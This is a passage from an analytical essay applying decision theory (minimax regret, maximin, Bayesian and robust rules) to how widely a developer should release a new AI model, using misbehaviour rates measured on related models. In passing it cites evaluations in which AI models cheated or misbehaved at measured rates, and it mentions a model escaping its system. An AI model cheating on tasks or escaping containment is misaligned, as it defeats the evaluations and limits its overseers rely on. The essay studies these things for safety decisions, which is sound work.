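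The formula also assumes that the new model's effect on one user doesn't depend on how many others have it. This assumption could fail if AI agents working for different users interact, or if one user's misuse harms everybody. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't limit the model to 57 per cent of users.

Manski calls the rule diversification, by analogy with an investor who holds several assets to spread risk. The two possible errors are deploying a model that is worse than the old one and withholding one that is better. Splitting users between the models leaves both errors possible but limits each to some of the users. Each user still gets either the new model or the old one. The title of an earlier Manski paper, *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, refers to this difference between the individual and society.

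The analogy is limited because an investor in standard theory diversifies out of risk aversion, meaning that each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the last. The minimax-regret share is fractional even when every unit of welfare counts equally, though risk aversion changes its size. Suppose the old model yields a welfare of 10 per task, the new one yields between 7 and 14, and the decision maker values the logarithm of average welfare. By Manski's formula for this case, the new model's share falls from 57 to 49 per cent.

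Diversifying investments is uncontroversial, but Manski has found that people object to diversifying treatments among humans because it seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though people end up with different ones. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Users who don't mind a lottery over which version of a writing tool they get may well mind one over which model handles their medical records.

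A split also produces evidence, because it is a randomised experiment. Under what Manski calls adaptive diversification, the decision maker recalculates the share for each new group as the range narrows. If the first month of use narrowed the range for the rate from 0–14 to 4–10 per cent, the share would rise to 67 per cent. The share for each group minimises that group's largest regret, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. A decision maker who only wanted to learn would usually start with far fewer people. According to Manski, treatment groups in trials for US drug approval usually have at most two or three thousand people, out of patient populations that can number in the millions.

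### Why maximin keeps the old model

With a range of −3 to 4, a decision maker who follows maximin withholds the model, because deploying it to any share could bring a loss. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a fairly mild condition, no test results, however good, change this decision.

Let w(s) be the welfare in state s if the old model stays in use, and B(s) the net benefit of deploying the new one. Suppose w(s) reaches its lowest value in at least one state where B(s) is zero or negative, so that replacing the old model would be no improvement in that worst case. Then keeping the old model regardless of the data is a maximin choice.

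To prove this, take any rule that turns test results into a share, and let d(s) be the average share it deploys in state s. Its expected welfare in that state is w(s) + B(s)d(s). Where B(s) is zero or negative, this cannot exceed w(s), so the rule's worst case is at most the lowest w(s) among those states. Always keeping the old model, regardless of the test results, has a worst case equal to the lowest w(s) among all states. The condition makes these two minimums equal, so no rule has a better worst case than always keeping the old model.

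In the running example, the old model's welfare is 0 in every state, so the condition holds. A rule that would deploy an unsafe model only one time in a million has an expected welfare of −3 divided by a million in the unsafe state. That is below 0, so under maximin the rule is worse than never deploying, however much good it would do if the model were safe.

When the condition fails, maximin can lead to the opposite extreme, full deployment. Suppose the decision maker adds a state in which a competitor's model causes a disaster, and welfare per task is −100 with the old model and −99 with the new one. Every choice has its worst outcome in this state, so the maximin choice is to deploy to everyone and gain 1 unit per task there. The possible loss of 3 from an unsafe model no longer affects the choice. The minimax-regret share stays at 57 per cent, because withholding the new model has a regret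 of only 1 in the added state.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) say a central objection to maximin is that it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs. They also examine the axioms from which John Milnor derived the criterion in 1954. These axioms allow a decision-maker to ignore states whose payoffs are always lower than those in all the others, as in the disaster. A follower of maximin could therefore ignore the disaster and go back to withholding, but would need to explain why this bad state doesn't count when others do.

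### A prior for an untested model

A Bayesian deploys to everyone if the prior mean of the new model's rate is below 8 per cent, and to no one if it is above. Splitting never gives higher expected welfare than the better of these two choices.

The usual objection is that little evidence supports a prior about an untested model. One analyst might centre the prior on 6 per cent, because model A is the new model's predecessor. Another might centre it on 10 per cent, the plain average of models A, B and C. They would make opposite decisions, and no test of the new model exists to settle who is right. Manski argues that a probability distribution is a form of knowledge, which a decision maker may not have.

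A Bayesian can reply that choosing the ends of the range also takes judgement, and that minimax regret is very sensitive to them. Raising the upper end from 14 to 20 per cent lowers the share from 57 to 40 per cent.

Ignoring good evidence also lowers the average net benefit. Suppose past releases justify a 90 per cent probability that the net benefit is 4 per task and a 10 per cent probability that it is −3. Deploying to 57 per cent of users instead of everyone then gives up an average of 1.4 per task.

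The all-or-nothing rule gives the same answer as a prior of one half. For a split, the corresponding prior gives 4 a probability of 3/7 and −3 a probability of 4/7. The expected net benefit is then zero, and the expected regret of deploying to a share a is

(3/7) × 4(1 − a) + (4/7) × 3a = 12/7.

The a cancels out, so every share has the same expected regret. A maximum can't be lower than an average, so no share can guarantee a regret below 12/7. The 57 per cent share guarantees 12/7, so it is the best possible. Statisticians call the prior used here the least favourable prior. They often describe the problem as a game in which an opponent, Nature, picks the prior that hurts the decision maker most.

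This guarantee is useful only when the alternative is a guess. If a developer has records of how rates changed across twenty similar releases, a prior based on them deserves more weight than the ends of a range. The guarantee is more useful for the first model trained by a new method, because two careful analysts could easily put the mean on different sides of 8 per cent.

### When several priors are credible

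The robust Bayes approach lies between the Bayesian and minimax-regret approaches. The decision maker lists every prior that seems credible, finds each choice's highest expected regret under any prior on the list, and picks the choice for which this is lowest. The result is the ordinary Bayesian choice if the list contains only one prior, and the minimax-regret choice if it contains all possible priors.

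Suppose the net benefit is either 4 or −3. A pessimist on the safety team gives 4 a probability of 0.3, and an optimist gives it 0.6. Deploying to everyone has an expected regret of 2.1 under the pessimist's prior, and withholding has an expected regret of 2.4 under the optimist's. Deploying to 57 per cent, the minimax-regret share, has an expected regret of 1.7 under both priors, and any other share has a higher expected regret under one of them. If the two probabilities had been 0.5 and 0.8, both above the break-even probability of 3/7, the robust choice would have been to deploy to everyone. In this simple case, if all the priors favour the same action, that action is the robust choice. Otherwise, the robust choice is the minimax-regret share.

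This helps in practice because the team only has to agree on whether any credible probability lies on the other side of 3/7, rather than on a single probability.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues study a version of this problem that suits evidence from other models. They put a single prior on the quantity that data can reveal, here an evaluated model's true rate, but no prior on where the new model's rate lies within the transport bound, which the data can't reveal. For example, suppose model A's true rate is equally likely to be 6 or 10 per cent, and the new model's rate is within 4 percentage points of it. The new model's range is then either 2 to 10 per cent or 6 to 14 per cent.

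The answer depends on when the decision maker considers the worst prior. In one method, the decision maker sees the test result and then judges each action against the worst prior for that result. The share is 75 per cent if model A's measured rate is below 8 per cent and 25 per cent otherwise.

Under the other method, the decision maker evaluates the whole rule before the test, against a single worst prior. If the measured rate has a standard error of 2 points, one of the best rules is to deploy to 87 per cent of users after a good result and 13 per cent after a bad one. These shares are more extreme to allow for misleading results. Averaged over possible test results, the share is still 75 per cent if model A's true rate is 6 per cent and 25 per cent if it is 10. If the standard error is 4 points, the best rule is to deploy to everyone after a good result and to no one after a bad one.

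Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend neither method over the other. A developer writing a release policy in advance has more reason to judge the whole rule, because the policy will apply to many test results. A regulator with one result to explain to the public may prefer to judge the action.

In a list of priors, a barely credible prior counts as much as a well-supported one. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) proposes giving each prior a weight that reflects its significance. Halpern and Leung are also concerned that updating each prior separately can prevent a decision maker from learning properly. If the team multiplies the optimist's expected regret by 0.8 and leaves the pessimist's unchanged, the share falls from 57 to 39 per cent. The team then has to justify the 0.8, which may be no easier than agreeing on a prior.

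### Options that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even if nobody takes the added option. Suppose the new model is unsafe if it has a suspected fault, and the old model has the same fault in a milder form. The developer could withhold the new model and put a strict filter on the old one. The filter gains 2 per task if the fault is real and loses 10 if it isn't, because it blocks so much harmless work.

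| Option | Welfare if safe | Welfare if unsafe | Regret if safe | Regret if unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Withhold and filter | −10 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Without the filter, the developer deploys. With the filter on the list, deploying an unsafe model has a regret of 5, because the filter would have gained 2 in that state. The developer now withholds, although the filter has by far the largest regret and nobody would choose it. Splitting users between the options doesn't remove the problem, because adding the filter still cuts the share who get the new model from 57 to 29 per cent, even though the best split leaves the filter unused.

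This violates an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) states the axiom as follows. Someone who would not choose an action from a small set of options should not choose it from a larger set. Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954 and considered it "very serious". Maximin and the Bayesian criterion satisfy the axiom because each scores an action without reference to the others.

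Manski replies that a decision maker faces one actual set of options and wants to do well in that set, so how they would choose from another set is irrelevant. Manski calls this principle "respect for actuality", and observes that Chernoff never argued that minimax-regret decisions lead to worse welfare. The change in the example also has a reason, because if the filter is available and the fault is real, a developer who deploys misses a gain of 2 as well as losing 3.

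Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats these violations as the sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the decision maker can't express as a single probability. A developer with a firm prior would keep the same preference between deploying and withholding, whatever other options were available.

Manski's reply is convincing when circumstances fix the options, such as for a doctor with two licensed drugs. It is weaker for AI deployment, where the developer designs the options and its staff may disagree about which to list. A safety team that wanted a smaller release could propose the filter. A sales team could propose removing the new model's safeguards, for a gain of 6 if the model is safe and a loss of 20 if it isn't. If that option is added to the original list instead of the filter, the share for the ordinary version rises from 57 to 86 per cent,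 even though nobody gets the version without safeguards.

Adding an option that another one dominates has no effect, because it never raises the best welfare available in any state. An added option matters only if it would be the best choice in some state the decision maker takes seriously. A regulator could therefore require the developer to fix the list of options before calculating any regrets, and to include only options it is able and willing to carry out. The developer could also repeat the calculation, leaving out each unchosen option in turn, and explain the decision more fully if the answer changes.

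## Weighing noisy results from several models

The shares worked out so far treat the ends of the range as exact. Real test results contain sampling error, so the decision maker has to consider both how similar each evaluated model is to the new one and how precise its results are. These considerations conflict in the running example, because B is the nearest model but has only 200 runs, while A is slightly further away and has 1,000.

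A model's margin is the break-even rate of 8 per cent minus the model's own rate. Deploying is right if the new model's margin is positive, and each percentage point of margin is worth 0.5 units of welfare per task. As before, L is the largest credible change in the rate per unit of distance and equals 1, so a model at distance d has a transport bound of L × d.

| Evaluated model | Measured rate | Margin | Standard error | Transport bound |
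|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | +2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| B | 10% | −2 | 2.12 | 3 |
| C | 14% | −6 | 1.73 | 5 |

### Deploying on a weighted sum

Ishihara and Kitagawa study rules under which the planner deploys when a weighted sum of the estimates is zero or more. The weights add up to 1, and the planner fixes them without looking at the estimates. Each estimate is normally distributed around its true value, with a known standard error σₖ.

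Two numbers describe any set of weights w. One is the standard deviation of the weighted sum,

s(w) = √(Σ wₖ²σₖ²).

The other is the worst bias, b(w), the furthest the weighted sum could be from the new model's true margin if there were no sampling error. When the weights are positive and the only assumption is bounded variation, b(w) is the weighted average of the transport bounds.

Suppose the new model's margin is t, which is positive, so that deploying is right. In the worst case the weighted sum is centred on t − b. It comes out negative with probability Φ((b − t)/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The expected regret is t times that probability. Taking the worst t gives

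largest regret = s × η(b/s), where η(a) is the largest value of t × Φ(a − t) over all t ≥ 0.

By symmetry, the same formula covers the opposite mistake of deploying an unsafe model. If bias is impossible, the largest regret is η(0) (about 0.17) times the standard deviation. This regret rises at an increasing rate as the bias grows.

To find the best weights, a computer calculates s, b and s × η(b/s) for a set of weights, then adjusts the weights until s × η(b/s) stops falling. Ishihara and Kitagawa report that this is quick and stable even with more than 100 studies.

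| Weights on A, B and C | Worst bias | Standard deviation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76%, 10%, 14% (by precision) | 4.0 | 0.66 | 2.9 points |
| One third each | 4.0 | 0.95 | 2.6 points |
| 25%, 75%, 0% (least squared error) | 3.2 | 1.61 | 1.7 points |
| 0%, 100%, 0% (least regret) | 3.0 | 2.12 | 1.5 points |

The precision-weighted average is the only one of the four that favours deployment here, and its largest regret is almost twice that of the best rule. The best rule relies entirely on B, although B has the fewest runs. B's measured rate is above break-even, so the decision maker withholds the new model.

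The third row minimises b² + s², the largest possible squared error in predicting the new model's margin. The decision, however, depends only on the sign of the prediction. A noisy estimate still often has the right sign, but bias pushes every estimate in the same direction. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that minimising regret therefore puts more emphasis on reducing bias than minimising squared error does. They prove that the squared-error weights never have more than 5.88 times the smallest achievable regret, and in their simulations the regret exceeded that minimum by at most about 40 per cent.

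Under these assumptions, adding a safety margin, such as deploying only if the weighted sum is at least 1 point, always raises the largest regret, because the margin acts as additional bias. A cautious developer should instead reflect that caution in the values of g, the gain from a task, and h, the harm from bad behaviour.

Significance tests build in a great deal of such caution. For a single study of the target population itself, requiring significance at the 5 per cent level is optimal only for someone who weights regret from a mistaken adoption about 102 times as heavily as regret from a missed improvement. At the 1 per cent level, the ratio is about 970. This result is by Aleksey Tetenov and is described in *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of this literature.

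### Job training for Japanese women

In Ishihara and Kitagawa's study of job training, the nearest trial for Japanese women aged 25 or over was the American one. It found that training raised employment by 7.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. A more distant but more precise trial in Nicaragua found a gain of 3.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The minimax-regret rule gives the American trial more than 0.6 of the weight and predicts that employment in Japan would rise by 5.9 points. The squared-error rule gives it about 0.3 and predicts a rise of 4.6 points. If training costs $1,500 per person and a new job pays $30,000 for a year, the programme has to raise employment by 5 points to pay for itself. Japan should therefore adopt the programme under the minimax-regret rule but not under the squared-error rule.

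Nobody ran the trial in Japan, so we can't tell which prediction was closer. But the example shows that the choice of criterion can reverse a decision even when the data and the transport assumption stay the same. The squared-error rule's largest regret is 11 per cent higher for Japan, 22 per cent for a similar group in Britain and 18 per cent for one in Peru.

A hierarchical Bayesian rule predicted only 2.9 points for Japan, and its largest regret was about three times the minimum. Worst-case regret isn't a fair test of the Bayesian approach, since a Bayesian tries to minimise average regret under the prior.

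### When the nearest model decides alone

Ishihara and Kitagawa considered only rules that deploy to everyone or no one. Stoye had already found the best rule for a single study, even allowing rules that deploy to only some users. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended that solution to many studies. Montiel Olea and colleagues then derived explicit formulas for Ishihara and Kitagawa's problem under bounded variation.

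The solution depends on how the nearest model's transport bound compares with its standard error σ. The dividing line is

L × d = √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25σ.

Below the line, sampling error is the main problem. The best rule is a threshold on a weighted sum of results, which can come from several models. Models beyond a certain distance get no weight, and among the rest, nearer or more precisely measured models get more. The Japanese example is in this region. By Ishihara and Kitagawa's measure of distance, the American trial's transport bound is about 2 points, well below 1.25 × 4.6, or 5.8.

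When the nearest model's transport bound is above 1.25σ, the gap between models is the main problem. An optimal rule then uses only the nearest model's result and splits users when that result is close to break-even. In the example, B's transport bound is 3 points, just above the threshold of 2.7, so this rule applies.

The figure 1.25 comes from analysing the rule "deploy if B's measured margin is positive". Suppose the new model's true margin is t and B's is 3 points lower. The expected regret is then t × Φ((3 − t)/σ). At t = 3, B's true margin is zero, so the rule gives the wrong decision half the time and the expected regret is 1.5. The slope there is 0.5 − 3 × 0.399/σ, where 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. The slope is zero when σ is 2.39, which is about 3 divided by 1.25.

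If σ is smaller than 2.39, the slope is negative, so the regret exceeds 1.5 for some t below 3. In those cases B is slightly worse than break-even and the new model is much better. With precise tests of B, the decision maker withholds a good model almost every time, whereas with noisier tests they would sometimes deploy it by luck. One of the best rules in this region, as Opocher describes it, is to add random noise to the estimate and follow the sign of the result. Splitting users has the same effect on average.

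The straight-line rule given by Montiel Olea and colleagues works as follows. It deploys to no one if the nearest model's measured margin is below −ρ and to everyone if it is above ρ. In between, the share rises in a straight line. The cut-off ρ solves

ρ = L × d × (1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)).

For B, ρ is 1.85 points. The decision maker would deploy to everyone if B's measured rate were below 6.15 per cent and to no one if it were above 9.85 per cent. B's measured rate is 10 per cent, so they deploy to no one.

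### More runs do not lower the largest regret

Above the line, the best rule's maximum regret is exactly L × d/2, half the nearest model's transport bound. In the example, that regret is 1.5 points, or 0.75 units of welfare per task.

No rule can do better. Suppose A, B and C all have true rates of 8 per cent. The new model's rate could then be 5 per cent or 11 per cent, since both are within every model's transport bound. The test results have the same distribution in both cases, so any given rule deploys to the same average share a in both. Its expected regret is 3(1 − a) if the new model's rate is 5 per cent and 3a if it is 11 per cent. These sum to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more.

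The argument doesn't depend on σ, so it holds even with unlimited runs. Adding models further away than B doesn't help either, because they could also be exactly at break-even. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the straight-line rule's expected regret never exceeds this minimum.

The next table varies the number of runs of B, supposing that its measured rate stays at 10 per cent.

| Runs of B | Best rule | Its largest regret | Largest regret of a plain threshold on B |
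|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Threshold, 90% weight on B and 10% on A | 1.63 points | 1.63 points |
| 100 | Threshold on B alone | 1.52 points | 1.52 points |
| 157 | Threshold on B alone | 1.50 points | 1.50 points |
| 200 | Split users near break-even | 1.50 points | 1.51 points |
| 1,000 | Split users near break-even | 1.50 points | 1.77 points |
| 100,000 | Split users near break-even | 1.50 points | 2.75 points |

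After about 157 runs, further testing of B does not reduce the largest regret. If a decision maker insists on deploying fully or not at all and keeps using a plain threshold on B, the largest regret even grows with more runs.

Evaluating another model closer to the new one would help much more. If that model were only 1 point away and its result had the same standard error as B's, the largest regret would fall from 1.5 to about 0.64 points. A convincing argument for a smaller L would also reduce the largest regret.

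Published AI evaluations probably fall above the line in most cases. In AISI's cheating test, GPT-5.4's rate had a standard error of 1.6 points, which puts the line at 2 points. The OpenAI models in that test differed by up to 2.7 points, and Gray Swan found much larger gaps between models from the same developer. If the transport bound is 5 or 10 points, another thousand runs of the old model would be a poor use of a developer's testing budget.

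That conclusion concerns the worst case, which occurs when the evaluated models are close to break-even. If B's true rate were 30 per cent, more runs would soon show that withholding was right. Opocher also points out that a guarantee on expected regret applies to a decision rule, not to the recommendation from a particular sample.

### Results that the best rule ignores

Relying on the nearest model alone can ignore decisive evidence. Suppose unlimited runs confirmed the measured rates of A, B and C. The intersection of their ranges is then 9 to 10 per cent, as before, so withholding is right. But the straight-line rule uses only B's range of 7 to 13 per cent, so it deploys to 17 per cent of users.

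The rule still minimises the largest regret, because losing a little in this situation doesn't affect the worst case. But someone who has already seen the results has no good reason to follow it. Ishihara and Kitagawa notice the same problem with their own rule. As the standard errors shrink to zero, all the weight moves to the nearest study, and the decision can contradict the intersection.

Ishihara and Kitagawa suggest limiting the worst case to values that the results have not ruled out. The planner builds a confidence set for the true effects and minimises the largest regret within it. As the data accumulate, the resulting decision generally converges to the one based on the intersection. This version is harder to compute, and they don't know whether it is ever exactly optimal.

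When the ranges for A, B and C are each widened to allow for sampling error, at a joint confidence level of 95 per cent, they overlap from 4.9 to 11.8 per cent. The midpoint of the overlap is 8.3 per cent, just above break-even, so a decision maker who must deploy to all users or none would withhold the model. One who can deploy to only some users would deploy to 45 per cent of them, according to the formula for a known range. Under the rule that uses only B, the decision maker would deploy to none.

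The difference arises partly because the formula guards equally against every rate in the confidence set, even those that fit the results badly. The straight-line rule has the better guarantee before testing, but the confidence set makes more use of the results once they exist, which seems preferable for a one-off decision when several models have informative results.

### Many rules are equally good

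Above the line, the straight-line rule is not the only best rule. Another, which Stoye found first, deploys to a share Φ(Y/v), where Y is the nearest model's measured margin and

v = √(2(L × d)²/π − σ²).

For B, v is 1.11 points. The next table compares the two rules with a plain threshold for several possible results, holding B's standard error fixed.

| Measured rate of B | Plain threshold | Straight-line rule | Smooth rule |
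|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 7% | 100% | 77% | 82% |
| 9% | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Any mixture of the straight-line and smooth rules has the same largest regret, so there are infinitely many best rules. Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, find nearly optimal rules by mixing plain thresholds. The straight-line rule is such a mixture, because it gives the same shares as drawing a threshold at random between −ρ and ρ for each user.

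This is awkward for a regulator, because two developers could use the same criterion, bounds and results and release the model to different shares of users. In an example based on the job-training data, Montiel Olea and colleagues set the transport bound at 18.75 points and the standard error at 3.9. If the estimated effect in the nearest study were 19 points, everyone would get the programme under the straight-line rule, but only 91 per cent would under the smooth rule.

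Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that splits users over the narrowest range of results. They prove that the straight-line rule has the narrowest range among rules that use the same estimate, treat good and bad results symmetrically, never lower the new model's share of users as the estimate improves, and change that share fastest near break-even. The smooth rule always splits users, even if one share is tiny. With the straight-line rule, a developer whose nearest model has a clear result can avoid the expense and possible unfairness of running two models.

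They also compare rules by the largest regret at each true rate of the nearest model. In the example, the straight-line rule does better than the smooth rule at every rate of B except 8 per cent, where both have a regret of 1.5. Deploying to half of users whatever the results has the same regret at 8 per cent but does worse at every other rate.

If B's true rate is 5 per cent, the plain threshold's largest regret is 0.47 points, compared with 0.62 for the straight-line rule and 0.63 for the smooth rule. Its overall worst case is higher, but only by about 0.005 points. With 200 runs of B, few developers would think it worth splitting users to remove that difference. The case for splitting becomes strong only when the transport bound is several times the standard error. In the job-training example, a plain threshold could lose up to 12.5 points, compared with 9.4 for the best rules.

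A developer can also calculate the largest transport bound at which the straight-line rule still gives full deployment. Suppose the nearest model misbehaved in 5 of 100 runs, so its measured margin is 3 points. Full deployment remains optimal up to a bound of about 3.6 points, although any bound above 3 points puts the top of the estimated range past break-even. If the model misbehaved in 10 of 200 runs instead, the limit falls to about 3.2 points. The limit is higher when the data are noisier because the noise already provides some of the hedging. A developer would probably have trouble convincing a regulator with this justification for full deployment.

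### No rule can be dismissed as dominated

A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it in expected welfare. Admissibility is the usual minimum requirement, but Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule meets it when the evaluated models leave the right decision open over some range of rates. In that case, admissibility cannot narrow the choice among several rules that are optimal by another criterion.

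That includes absurd rules, such as deploying only if B misbehaves in more than 15 per cent of its runs. Suppose another rule never does worse than this one. When B's true rate is 8 per cent, the new model's rate could be 5 or 11 per cent. On average, the other rule must deploy at least as much as this one in the first case and at most as much in the second. B's results have the same distribution in both cases, so each rule deploys the same average share in both, and the two rules' average shares must be equal.

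The same reasoning applies whenever B's true rate is between 5 and 11 per cent and the other evaluated models also leave the decision open. With normal data, two rules with the same average share throughout such a region must be the same rule, a property called completeness. Counts of bad runs out of a fixed number have this property too, so the result doesn't depend on the normal approximation.

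No other rule dominates the absurd rule, because the absurd rule does well in states where the new model is safe exactly when B is dangerous. The transport bound allows such states near break-even. If testers had evaluated the new model itself, a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin would apply, and every rule other than a simple threshold would be dominated.

Admissibility is therefore not a reason to use a rule that relies on other models' results. A developer that defends its release policy by saying that no alternative is better in every case has not shown that the policy is good. It has to name a stronger criterion, such as minimax regret or expected welfare under a stated prior.

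### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

These solutions rest on assumptions that suit average effects in economics better than rates of bad behaviour.

The exact results require symmetry, meaning that if a set of margins is possible, so is the same set with every sign reversed. With a break-even rate of 8 per cent, a margin of −20 points corresponds to a rate of 28 per cent, but a margin of +20 points would require an impossible rate of −12 per cent. Ishihara and Kitagawa's method also requires that adding any constant to all the margins gives another possible set, so the margins can have no upper or lower limit.

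Ishihara and Kitagawa argue that natural limits matter less when the standard errors and transport bounds are small compared with the possible range of effects. This holds for B, whose 3-point bound around 8 per cent stays well above zero. If the nearest model's transport bound is 12 points, however, the symmetric solution has a largest regret of 6 points, based on a new model with an impossible rate of −4 per cent. If the decision maker knows the nearest model's rate exactly and leaves out impossible rates, the largest regret is 5.3 points. This worst case occurs when the nearest model's rate is 12 per cent and the new model's could be anywhere from 0 to 24 per cent.

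The recommended share changes too. If the nearest model's rate is exactly 8 per cent, the symmetric rules deploy to half of users, but the new model's actual range of 0 to 20 per cent gives a share of 40 per cent. The error is greatest when the evaluated models provide no information. In Stoye's original version, where welfare effects lie between −1 and 1, the best rule ignores the data and deploys to half of users once the transport bound reaches 1. But for the new model in the example, a range of 0 to 100 per cent gave a share of only 8 per cent.

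Transport bounds may be asymmetric, since bad behaviour may spread more easily than good behaviour. With one evaluated model, this is easy to fix. If the new model's rate could be anywhere from 2 points below B's to 6 points above it, the decision maker can add 2 points to B's rate and use a symmetric bound of 4 points.

The normal approximation fails when bad behaviour is rare. A model with a true rate of 0.8 per cent, the figure Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, has a 45 per cent chance of showing no failures in 100 independent runs. Its estimated standard error would then be zero, and its rate would enter the formulas as if it were known exactly. Yet a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would also pass all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

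The standard error also changes with the rate, although the theory treats it as fixed and known. With 200 runs, it is 1 point at a true rate of 2 per cent and 2.5 points at 14 per cent. The formula for s(w) also assumes that errors in different models' results are independent. If the models attempted the same exercises, an unusually easy set could make them all look safer, and averaging would reduce the error less than the formula implies.

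Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) remove some of these restrictions in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*. They note that data are rarely exactly normal and justify the normal model as an approximation for large samples. Their method also handles some problems without symmetry. It centres the approximation on the true rates that would make the decision hardest if they were known. In the 12-point example above, that would be a nearest model at 12 per cent, not 8. The approximation still needs enough failures in the data to be accurate, so it is unreliable for a test with no failures.

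*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) avoids the normal approximation by using counts of successes and failures. Its algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses the best rule against all the states chosen so far, and the other chooses the state with the highest regret for the rules chosen so far. The average of the chosen rules gradually approaches a minimax-regret rule.

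In a test with 300 observations of each of two treatments, the algorithm had to search about 10^13,637 possible rules. After 51 minutes on a desktop computer, it found a rule whose largest regret was within 0.000001 of the known answer. Guggenberger and Huang's main examples use data on the treatments being considered, so a developer would have to add the untested model's rate to each state and limit it by the transport bound. With one evaluated model, each state would have only two rates, which should be manageable. Computing time rises exponentially with the number of rates, so handling many evaluated models would be much harder.

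## Severe harm and releases that cannot be undone

So far, the largest possible loss from deployment has been about the same size as the largest possible gain. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm than good. The largest possible loss then mostly determines the minimax-regret choice.

With a known range, the share of users who get the new model is the largest gain divided by the sum of the largest gain and the worst loss. The next table keeps the largest gain at 1.

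| Worst loss | Share deployed | Largest regret at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 |
| Unbounded | None | 1 |

The best share shrinks almost as fast as the loss grows, so the total loss stays below 1 even if the worst happens. Withholding the model from everyone has a largest regret of 1 in every row. Once the worst loss reaches 100, choosing the best share instead lowers the largest regret by only 0.01. If the loss has no limit, any positive share has infinite regret, so the decision maker withholds the model.

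### Where a limit on the loss could come from

In the running example, the worst loss depends on the highest credible rate of bad behaviour and on h, the harm from each instance. The rate can't exceed 100 per cent, but h has no such limit. Suppose h could be as high as 5,000 instead of 50. At a rate of 14 per cent, deploying would lose 696 per task, and the share would be 0.6 per cent. If better evidence lowered the highest credible rate to 10 per cent, the share would rise only to 0.8 per cent.

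The best limits on the worst possible loss come from what the model can reach. If a customer lets a model edit one database and keeps a backup, the worst loss is roughly the cost of restoring the database plus the work lost in the meantime. This holds only if the model can't get out of the system. Past accidents are a weaker guide, because the worst accident so far may not be the worst possible. The loss of all human life would be an outer limit, but people disagree enormously about what number to put on it.

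A Bayesian has a related problem. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, a paper on the economics of climate change, considers an uncertain parameter that scales up the damage from shocks. After the analyst learns about this parameter from data, the distribution of damage has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme damage still has a substantial probability. The expected loss can then depend mainly on where the analyst cuts off the tail.

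### How this differs from a ban

Unlike a precautionary ban, which follows maximin, minimax regret counts the benefit forgone by not deploying. If the worst loss is 100, raising the possible gain from 1 to 200 raises the share deployed from 1 to 67 per cent. At a gain of 200, a decision maker who must deploy fully or not at all deploys.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers hazards to which nobody can assign a probability, potentially including those of AI. It explains that ignoring benefits is a mistake because eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, create new risks or prevent "miracles". Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Minimax regret allows such trade-offs as long as the worst loss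 is finite, because a large enough gain can always justify deployment.

Minimax regret isn't always more permissive than maximin either. *Incertitude scientifique et décision publique* compares maximising the lowest expected welfare (maximin) with minimising the largest expected regret (minimax regret), over a set of credible probabilities. In its economic example, minimax regret is more cautious whenever the two lead to different choices. It can't be more cautious in the running example, because maximin already withholds the model from everyone.

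In practice, though, the decision can depend on an arbitrary limit. Someone who wants a ban can nearly get one by claiming a worst loss of 10,000, but an opponent can bring the share back to 50 per cent by claiming that the model might cure cancer, for a gain of 10,000. If neither the gain nor the loss has a limit, the formula gives no answer.

A regulator therefore has to defend two numbers, the largest gain and the worst loss. Minimax regret can lead to a very different decision from a ban when both numbers are well supported, but if the worst loss is a guess, the result depends mostly on how pessimistic that guess is.

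### When harm does not grow in proportion to use

Splitting a population between treatments can protect it from disaster. Manski imagines a new disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One saves everyone who takes it, everyone else dies, and nobody can take both. The second treatment has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one. If everyone takes it, there is a 30 per cent chance that humanity dies out. If 70 per cent take it and 30 per cent take the other, at least 30 per cent of people survive.

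Splitting users may not give the same protection with an AI model, because a single copy could cause a catastrophe. If so, deploying the model to 1 per cent of users risks the same loss as deploying it to everyone, but forgoes 99 per cent of the gain if the model is safe. Full deployment therefore dominates every partial release. Manski's proof that the minimax-regret choice is a split doesn't apply in this case, because it requires regret to change continuously with the share of users who get the model, and here regret jumps when the first copy is deployed.

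That leaves the all-or-nothing rule, under which the decision maker deploys only if the largest gain exceeds the worst loss.

| Largest gain | Worst loss | Harm in proportion to use | One copy is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 57% | Everyone |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | No one |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | No one |

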